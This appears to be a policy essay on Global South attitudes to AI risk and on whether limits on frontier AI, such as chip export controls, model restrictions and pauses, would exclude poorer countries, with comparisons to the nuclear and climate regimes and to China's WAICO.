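In door-to-door surveys, the difficulty is that some people give opinions about AI without having heard of it. In Pew's survey, 49% of Kenyans had heard nothing about AI, but only 9% gave no answer when asked how they felt about it, so about four in ten must have expressed a feeling about a technology they had never heard of. Their answers may reflect a general attitude to new machines, or politeness to the interviewer. In India, by contrast, 26% gave no answer, so the low figure for concern there seems to reflect uncertainty more than calm. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* adds that the meaning of "AI" shifts, so even well-informed people may have different things in mind.

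### Questions that pollsters seldom ask

Pollsters have asked far more about jobs than about disaster. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* catalogues 1,785 questions from 50 countries. Its four groups of questions on extinction, catastrophe and loss of control contain 33 questions in total, and no group covers more than ten countries. The group on whether AI will take the respondent's own job alone has 35 questions from 24 countries. Pollsters have therefore given people in most of the South few chances to say they fear extinction, which could make the fear look rarer than it is.

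Many people agreed where pollsters did ask. In the two groups that cover ten countries each, agreement averaged about 49% on extinction or catastrophe and 62% on loss of control. These averages do not separate richer countries from poorer ones.

Answers to open-ended questions give a different impression. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, an AI interviewer asked users of the company's chatbot, Claude, what they wanted and did not want from AI, and software then sorted the answers. According to AI Scroll's *What 81,000 People Want from AI*, 6.7% raised existential risk, while 16.3% worried about losing mental skills and 13.6% named misinformation. heise online's *AI Use* reports that users in South America, Africa and parts of Asia were more optimistic than Europeans. All respondents already used Claude, so the study excluded people without access and those who avoid AI because they fear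 it.

People who do not mention extinction may still agree that it is a serious risk when asked directly. They answer an open question with what comes to mind first, while a direct question can suggest a fear they had never considered. Neither measures the true level of concern, but the 6.7% and the 49% are less contradictory than they look. The low figure also comes from users all over the world, so it does not show that the North worries about extinction or that the South does not.

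### Experts in different regions

In 2024 the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI ran a "risk pulse check" with about 350 experts from all regions, and a separate survey of AI's opportunities with about 120. The wide geographical spread was valuable because much earlier work on AI risk had come from a few rich countries, but it left few people in each region. An even split of the 350 among the UN's five regional groups would have put 70 in each. Even with random sampling, two groups of that size would have to differ by about 17 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The real uncertainty is larger because there is no complete list of AI experts to sample from at random.

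In a later survey of AI researchers, reported in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% were most worried about an out-of-control AI threatening human existence, which was not among the top ten concerns. The lead coder, who read thousands of answers, describes the researchers' concerns as more immediate and social than "the extinction narratives suggest". If so, the people who build AI fit the stereotype of the South better than that of the North. But the 3% counts only those who put existential risk first. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction and a near certainty of mass disinformation could easily name disinformation as their main worry.

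The two surveys cannot show whether expert opinion changed between them, because their questions and respondents differed. The second also gives a single figure for researchers worldwide, so it does not show whether experts in Nairobi rank the dangers differently from experts in London.

### Concern and priority

Concern is how much someone fears a danger, and priority is where that danger ranks among all the problems that need attention. A nurse in Malawi might rate her fear of an AI disaster at seven out of ten and her fear of power cuts at nine, while an accountant in Munich might rate the same dangers at four and two. If a pollster asks each for their biggest worry, only the accountant will name AI, even though the nurse fears it more.

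People also rank problems by what they can do about them and what it would cost. The nurse can press her government for better electricity, but neither she nor her government has much influence over a laboratory in California. The Call for Control did not require Kenya or South Africa to spend anything, so their signatures are consistent with high concern about existential risk but low priority for it, as is the African Union's single mention of the subject.

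| Source | What people answered | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Poushter and colleagues | Whether AI in daily life makes them concerned or excited | General concern |
| The Star, on Gallup International | Whether AI could replace their own job | Concern about one harm |
| GZERO Media, on Public First | Whether AI is among their top concerns | Priority among all problems |
| Responsible AI UK | What worries them most about AI | Priority among AI's harms |
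| Anthropic | What they do not want from AI | Which fears come to mind |

Public First asked both where AI ranks among other problems and what people fear about it, so it comes closest to separating the two. Among countries where AI ranks low, its researchers could compare those where fear of losing control is common with those where it is uncommon. That would still not show how strong the fear is.

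A better survey would ask people in rich and poor countries the same questions in their own languages, with face-to-face interviews wherever many people are offline. Interviewers would first ask whether someone had heard of AI, read out a short neutral description, and accept "don't know" as an answer. People would then rate each danger separately, including job loss, fraud, surveillance, AI-assisted attacks, loss of control and extinction, and say how likely they think it is. They would finally divide an imaginary public budget between AI safety and needs such as electricity, clinics and wages.

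Some measures cost a poor country almost nothing, so the budget question would not be enough on its own. Interviewers could also ask whether the government should support international limits on the most powerful AI, first if the limits had no effect on access and then if they delayed new models by a year. A drop in support would show how many people want protection but would not give up access for it. Asking Germans and Americans the same two questions would test the other half of the common claim, that people in the North care enough about extinction to give something up.

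## Whether limits on the most powerful AI would shut poorer countries out

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix). Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reported that he also wanted people to limit how fast AI's capabilities grow and what kind they are. He worried that a few would set the pace at the frontier while restrictions held everyone else back, and that a safety agenda could then become a strategy of exclusion. Since everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, he said, decisions about them "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals".

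Pakistan held this view before the 2026 calls for pacing. In September 2025 its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told a UN debate that AI must not become "a tool of coercion, or technological monopoly", according to Dawn's *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. Whether the fear is justified depends on which limits governments choose, because controls on chips and controls on finished models affect different countries.

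### What each limit does, and to whom

Under US export controls, an American company needs a government licence to sell advanced AI chips to certain countries. If the government refuses, the buyer has few alternatives because Nvidia dominates the market. China has been the main target since October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much wider rule that exempted 18 allies and would have capped sales to most other countries, including all of Africa, Latin America and South Asia. The Trump administration dropped it that May, just before companies had to comply.

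The abandoned rule is the closest any government has come to the lockout that Dar described. Orders of up to about 1,700 top chips did not count towards its caps, and a country could normally import about 50,000 by the end of 2027. India had reason to worry, because it plans to have 62,000 chips in service. But researchers and developers in all 54 African countries have fewer than 1,000 chips between them, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill (cited in Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). Most African buyers run out of money or electricity long before they could import 50,000.

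American chip policy now depends more on relations with particular governments. In 2026 Washington relaxed its curbs on the United Arab Emirates after the Emirates supported it in the Iran conflict, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. This supports Pakistan's complaint, because a country that gains access by helping in a war can presumably lose it over a political dispute, and neither reason has much to do with AI safety.

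*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and have made countries less willing to cooperate on its risks. Most of the contributors work for Chinese companies, universities or public bodies, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Their point about cooperation is still plausible, because a government that suspects a safety rule is a trade weapon has less reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

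Licensing by training compute would require developers to get permission before training a model with more than a set number of operations. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires this, so nobody has lost the right to train a model under such a scheme. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It requires developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to notify the European Commission, test the models and report serious incidents, but they do not need a licence to begin training.

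A high threshold would not affect most of the South. If a good chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training, a thousand of them, slightly more than Gill's figure for Africa, would need to run continuously for about eight years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. India's 38,000 chips could do it in 11 weeks if they all worked on one model. The countries that a licence might stop are therefore China, India, the Gulf monarchies and a few others with large data centres. The danger for smaller countries would come later, because better training methods let developers get the same abilities with less compute, and regulators might respond by lowering the threshold until it covered a university laboratory in Nairobi.

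Governments have already restricted finished models. In June 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic's Mythos 5 over fears that it would aid cyberattacks. About two weeks later officials let the company supply it to some "trusted" American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted its export limits on Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5 after a national security review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

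The block was short and also affected Americans, so it did little lasting harm to anyone abroad. But American firms got Mythos back first, and foreign governments had no part in deciding who counted as trusted. The order matters because Mythos is good at finding software flaws, and a bank in Karachi may run the same software as a bank in New York. If only the New York bank can use it to search for flaws, the Karachi bank must wait for a patch while attackers look for the same flaws.

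A company could reduce the problem by giving restricted models to national cyber response teams everywhere, though most low-income countries don't have one. A similar problem arises in biology, where a developer that reserves detailed help with dangerous pathogens for vetted laboratories may find it easier to vet Stanford than a vaccine maker in Senegal.

Rules against open-weight models could exclude the most people, since a downloaded model is often the only capable one that a small university can adapt and run itself. Neither the EU nor the United States has a general ban on publishing weights, and the EU exempts some open-source developers from part of its paperwork. So far, nobody in the South has lost access to open models because of a safety rule. The case for a ban is still serious, because nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. A narrower ban would apply only to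 models that independent testers had found to give substantial help with, say, making a biological weapon.

### What a delay would cost

The IMF estimate that Dunya News reported, a gain of about 4% in Sub-Saharan Africa's output over ten years under the right conditions, gives a rough idea of what poorer countries would lose by waiting. If the gain comes evenly, output rises by 0.4% a year because of AI. A 90-day delay is about a quarter of a year, so in year ten the region would be poorer by

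4% × (90 ÷ 365) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.1%.

On an economy of roughly $2 trillion, that is about $2 billion. The loss stays at that level until the delayed gains catch up, and totals about 1% of one year's output, or $20 billion. That matters in countries where many people lack electricity, but it is far less than being shut out permanently.

But it assumes that the delay holds up all use of AI. A limit on new frontier models would still let existing ones spread, and much of the region's gain would presumably come from people starting to use models that are already available. The table shows the loss in year ten under the original assumption and under the assumption that a quarter of the ten-year gain depends on models that developers have yet to release.

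| Limit | Loss if it holds up all AI use | Loss if it affects only new frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A single delay of 90 days | 0.1% | 0.025% |
| A 90-day pause after every six months of development | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| No access for the first five years | 2% | 0.5% |
| No access for all ten years | 4% | 1% |

To explain the second row, suppose developers normally take six months to build a new generation of models and must then stop for three months before starting the next. They work at two-thirds of their old speed, so after ten years they have made less than seven years' progress. If only the release of each model is delayed and work on the next continues, the lag does not accumulate. Diplomats who hear a proposal for "90 days" should therefore ask whether it would delay release or pause development, because by year ten the lag from a pause could be thirteen times as long.

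The quarter is an assumption, and the true share could be much higher if future models are far better at speaking Chichewa or repairing power grids. If the gains start slowly and speed up, so that the total grows with the square of elapsed time, a 90-day delay costs about 0.2% in year ten, twice as much as if the gains grew evenly. A country that doesn't meet the IMF's conditions would lose nothing from the delay, because it would not have had the gain.

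Poorer countries can weigh the cost of a delay against the protection it gives them. If an AI disaster would cost the region a full year's output, a 90-day delay to all AI use pays for itself when it lowers the chance of that disaster by one percentage point. If the delay affects only new frontier models, a quarter of a point is enough. A finance minister might accept that trade only if outside experts used the delay for testing.

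The arithmetic leaves out competition. A call centre in Accra could permanently lose contracts to rivals in other countries if a limit applied only to Ghana, whereas a delay that applied everywhere would keep it level with them. The table therefore estimates losses for a region that loses no business to competitors during the delay, as when the delay applies everywhere. Dar complained about unequal restrictions, and the IMF figure probably understates the damage they would do.

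### The nuclear bargain

Governments have twice asked poorer states to accept limits on a technology that richer states already had. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep theirs for the time being. All other members gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members able to help agreed to share equipment and knowledge. All members, including the five, also agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

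The International Atomic Energy Agency has helped the treaty's poorer members set up radiotherapy for cancer, breed hardier crops and control insect pests. Far fewer got nuclear power, and cost was as great an obstacle as any rule. South Africa has the only working nuclear power station in Africa, although Egypt is building one. The five nuclear powers have dismantled many warheads since the Cold War, but they still have thousands, and more than half a century after the treaty none of them has disarmed.

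Exporters also tightened the terms after poorer states had signed the treaty. India, which had not signed, tested a bomb in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales. In 2008 they made an exception for India but not for Pakistan, which had not signed either. This may partly explain why a Pakistani minister was so quick to see a safety proposal as gatekeeping.

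The treaty is a poor model for AI because it binds mainly the countries that receive help and because software is easy to copy. A supplier can stop delivering uranium, and inspectors can count fuel rods, but a government that has received a model's weights can duplicate them in an afternoon. Peaceful and harmful uses are also harder to separate in AI. A radiotherapy machine cannot destroy a city, but a model that helps engineers find and repair flaws in a hospital's software can find the same flaws for a criminal.

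The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows the danger of cutoff dates, because it gave a permanent privilege to countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. An AI agreement that let companies keep whatever they had built by 2026, and required a licence from everyone after that, would give American and Chinese developers the same kind of privilege. An agreement based on what a model can do would at least apply equally to a newcomer and to OpenAI.

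### The climate bargain

The Global South Alliance and its partners want to apply to AI the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" from the 1992 UN climate convention. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, only the richer countries took on binding targets, so China, India and every African state were free to let their emissions grow.

Developing countries got freedom from emissions limits sooner than they got climate money. In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for them by 2020. By the OECD's count, rich countries first reached that sum in 2022, and much of it was loans. In 2024 they agreed to lead an effort to raise $300 billion a year by 2035, after developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and global emissions kept rising. The bargain left poorer countries room to develop, but many are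 now suffering the climate damage it failed to prevent.

In one respect the principle suits AI better than climate. Exempting China and India from emission targets left a large and growing share of the world's pollution uncontrolled. But negotiators could exempt nearly every poor country from a limit on frontier AI training with almost no added danger, because countries like Malawi have no means of doing such training.

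If the exemption covered everything on a country's territory, an American company could rent a data centre there and train whatever it liked. The exemption should therefore depend on who controls the training and how powerful the model is. Kazakhstan's planned one-gigawatt data centre would fall under the limit when a frontier developer used it, but not when Kazakh researchers trained a small model for their own schools.

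The comparison with climate change fails on timing. Emissions do harm gradually, so governments can miss a target, pay some compensation and try again. A single developer that ignored a limit might cause an AI disaster by itself, and money promised for thirteen years later would do little for the victims. Responsibility is also less settled, because scientists can estimate each country's share of the warming, but nobody can yet assign blame for an AI catastrophe that has not happened. Poor states would have to base their claim on who profits from the risk and who can afford to reduce it.

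### Chinese open-weight models

A country that feared being shut out of Western AI could turn to China's open-weight models. Caixin's *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立 29个创始成员国签署协定* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General Guterres, speaking in Shanghai in July 2026, called openness an important way to share AI's abilities and praised China's experience with it.

Open weights protect users against interruptions like the one Anthropic's customers had in June. A ministry that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer goes bankrupt or a foreign government forbids further exports. Engineers can train it on local languages without asking permission. Price is another advantage. The economist Alicia García Herrero writes in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments published by CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies, that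 Moonshot's Kimi K3 approaches the quality of frontier models at a fraction of Western list prices.

Chip controls can restrict the use of open models even when the rules don't cover the models themselves, because a free model still needs expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers set during training. If each takes up half a byte, which is already heavy compression, loading the model takes 1,400 gigabytes of memory, or at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Serving a whole health system would take many more. A small open-weight model can run on a good laptop, but it will be much less capable.

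Users also cannot count on companies continuing to release open models. García Herrero argues that the companies struggle to make money, because nobody can charge much for a model that anyone may download. Fierce competition in China has reduced their margins further. Investors or officials could decide at any time that the next model should stay closed. Countries would keep the versions they had, but these would slowly become outdated.

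Strict limits could also weaken safety. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, refers to studies in which the safety protections of some leading Chinese models were easier to get round, or "jailbreak", than those of comparable Western ones. If a limit covers only closed American models, customers in Lagos or Dhaka may move to models with weaker protections. The limit would then cause both the exclusion that Dar feared and more of the misuse it was meant to prevent. Any agreement on frontier models would have to include the Chinese developers to be either fair or effective.

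### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other states signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping presented it as an answer to "the call of the Global South", according to the Chinese state media report *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (Xinhua, 2026). Eight more states joined soon afterwards, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37 members.

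| Region | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | 16 | China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Pakistan, Vietnam |
| Africa | 13 | Algeria, Ethiopia, Kenya, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Europe | 3 | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

India, Nigeria, Bangladesh and Barbados do not belong to WAICO, so it does not represent the South as a whole. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa are members and also signed the Call for Control that Finland and Norway launched. Those three governments evidently see no need to choose between Chinese help with access to AI and a European campaign for safety.

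The law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) went through the agreement article by article. He writes that it covers only civilian AI and that members want to make the technology more accessible and deal with its risks together. They also plan to match countries that need AI with suppliers, align their standards and develop open-source models. Any state may apply to join, and a member can leave with a year's notice. Members' contributions follow the scale of the Universal Postal Union, which has a special class for the least developed countries. Companies and individuals may also give money if the organisation's Council agrees.

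China has no veto under the terms Magliveras describes. The Council seeks consensus, and if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided two-thirds of all members attend. At least 25 of the 37 members would have to attend, and if only 25 came and all voted, 17 could carry a decision. The thirteen African members would need only four allies in such a meeting, a much stronger position than any of them has in the Security Council.

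Countries have to ratify the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) before they can take part in its decisions. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and China's legislature had approved it by 11 November, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), which quotes the foreign ministry's count of 38 founding members. If WAICO starts with three members, two can hold a valid meeting and settle the budget, rules of procedure and staffing. Kenya or South Africa could influence those decisions by ratifying early, but would find them hard to reverse if they joined later.

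The benefits for members are still modest. Xi promised 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Divided among the 134 countries in the developing world's UN bloc, that would be seven or eight places a year for each. Blablová also mentions cooperation centres and an AI-powered weather warning system, but suspects that WAICO mostly gathers under one name what China was already doing with individual countries.

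It may create dependence more through habit than through votes. Officials who train in China on Chinese models and technical standards will tend to buy what they know, much as Kwet feared South African pupils would with Microsoft's software. Blablová expects norms to spread more through infrastructure and installed models than through documents. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an organisation that defends free expression, warns in the same collection that China's idea of "cyber sovereignty" leaves governments free to control information regardless of human rights law. Some member governments would welcome that, but their citizens, who have no seat on the Council, may not.

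Members can limit the risk by keeping their data in formats that work with any model, buying from more than one country and insisting on a right to test what they install. That takes skilled staff, which the 5,000 training places are supposed to provide. American policy may matter as much as Chinese generosity. Blablová suggests that Washington's rapid policy changes on access to Anthropic's models make China look like the more predictable partner.

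### On what terms poorer states would accept limits

Pakistan is the clearest example of a Southern government accepting pacing with conditions attached. The Southern signatories of the Call for Control accepted mandatory testing along with a promise not to widen the gap in access. Other governments made similar demands at the UN without offering to accept limits in return, so it is an inference that meeting those demands would win their support. Mia Mottley's demands for liability and an emergency switch also came without such an offer.

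| Term | Who has asked for it | Evidence that someone has met it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in a forum open to every state | Pakistan, Barbados, South Africa, DR Congo | Poorer states' objections change the text of a rule before it takes effect |
| Restraint by the leaders as well as the followers | Pakistan | Independent inspectors confirm that leading companies have paused development, and not just public release |
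| No wider gap in access | Signatories of the Call for Control | Restricted models reach approved users in Kenya as soon as approved users in the United States |
| Technology, training and affordable use | Bangladesh, DR Congo | Donors have paid the money, and engineers are using the chips |
| The right to build national models | India | Public records show few refused chip orders from buyers who train below the limit |

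The second row is the hardest to check, because a company can keep using a model it has not released. On 24 November Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods of verifying risks and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Southern states have their own reason to want such verification, because without it they would be slowing down, or bearing the losses from a slowdown, while relying on the word of the companies they suspect of gatekeeping. Because the United States rejects global governance of AI, UN inspectors are unlikely to enter a Californian laboratory soon. National inspectors who share their findings would be a weaker substitute.

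The forum faces an early test when governments meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 for the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It would be a meaningful sign if a government that controls chips or models agreed to publish which buyers it refuses and why, and gave those buyers a way to appeal. High attendance would show little, since 163 delegations came to the first Dialogue.

Access is easier to measure. In June 2026, the export limits on Mythos ended four days after Washington allowed some American firms to use it. Ending the limits allowed sales abroad but did not guarantee them, so researchers would also need the date when the first hospital or bank in a poorer country began using the model. With both dates for each restricted release, they could see whether the wait was getting longer.
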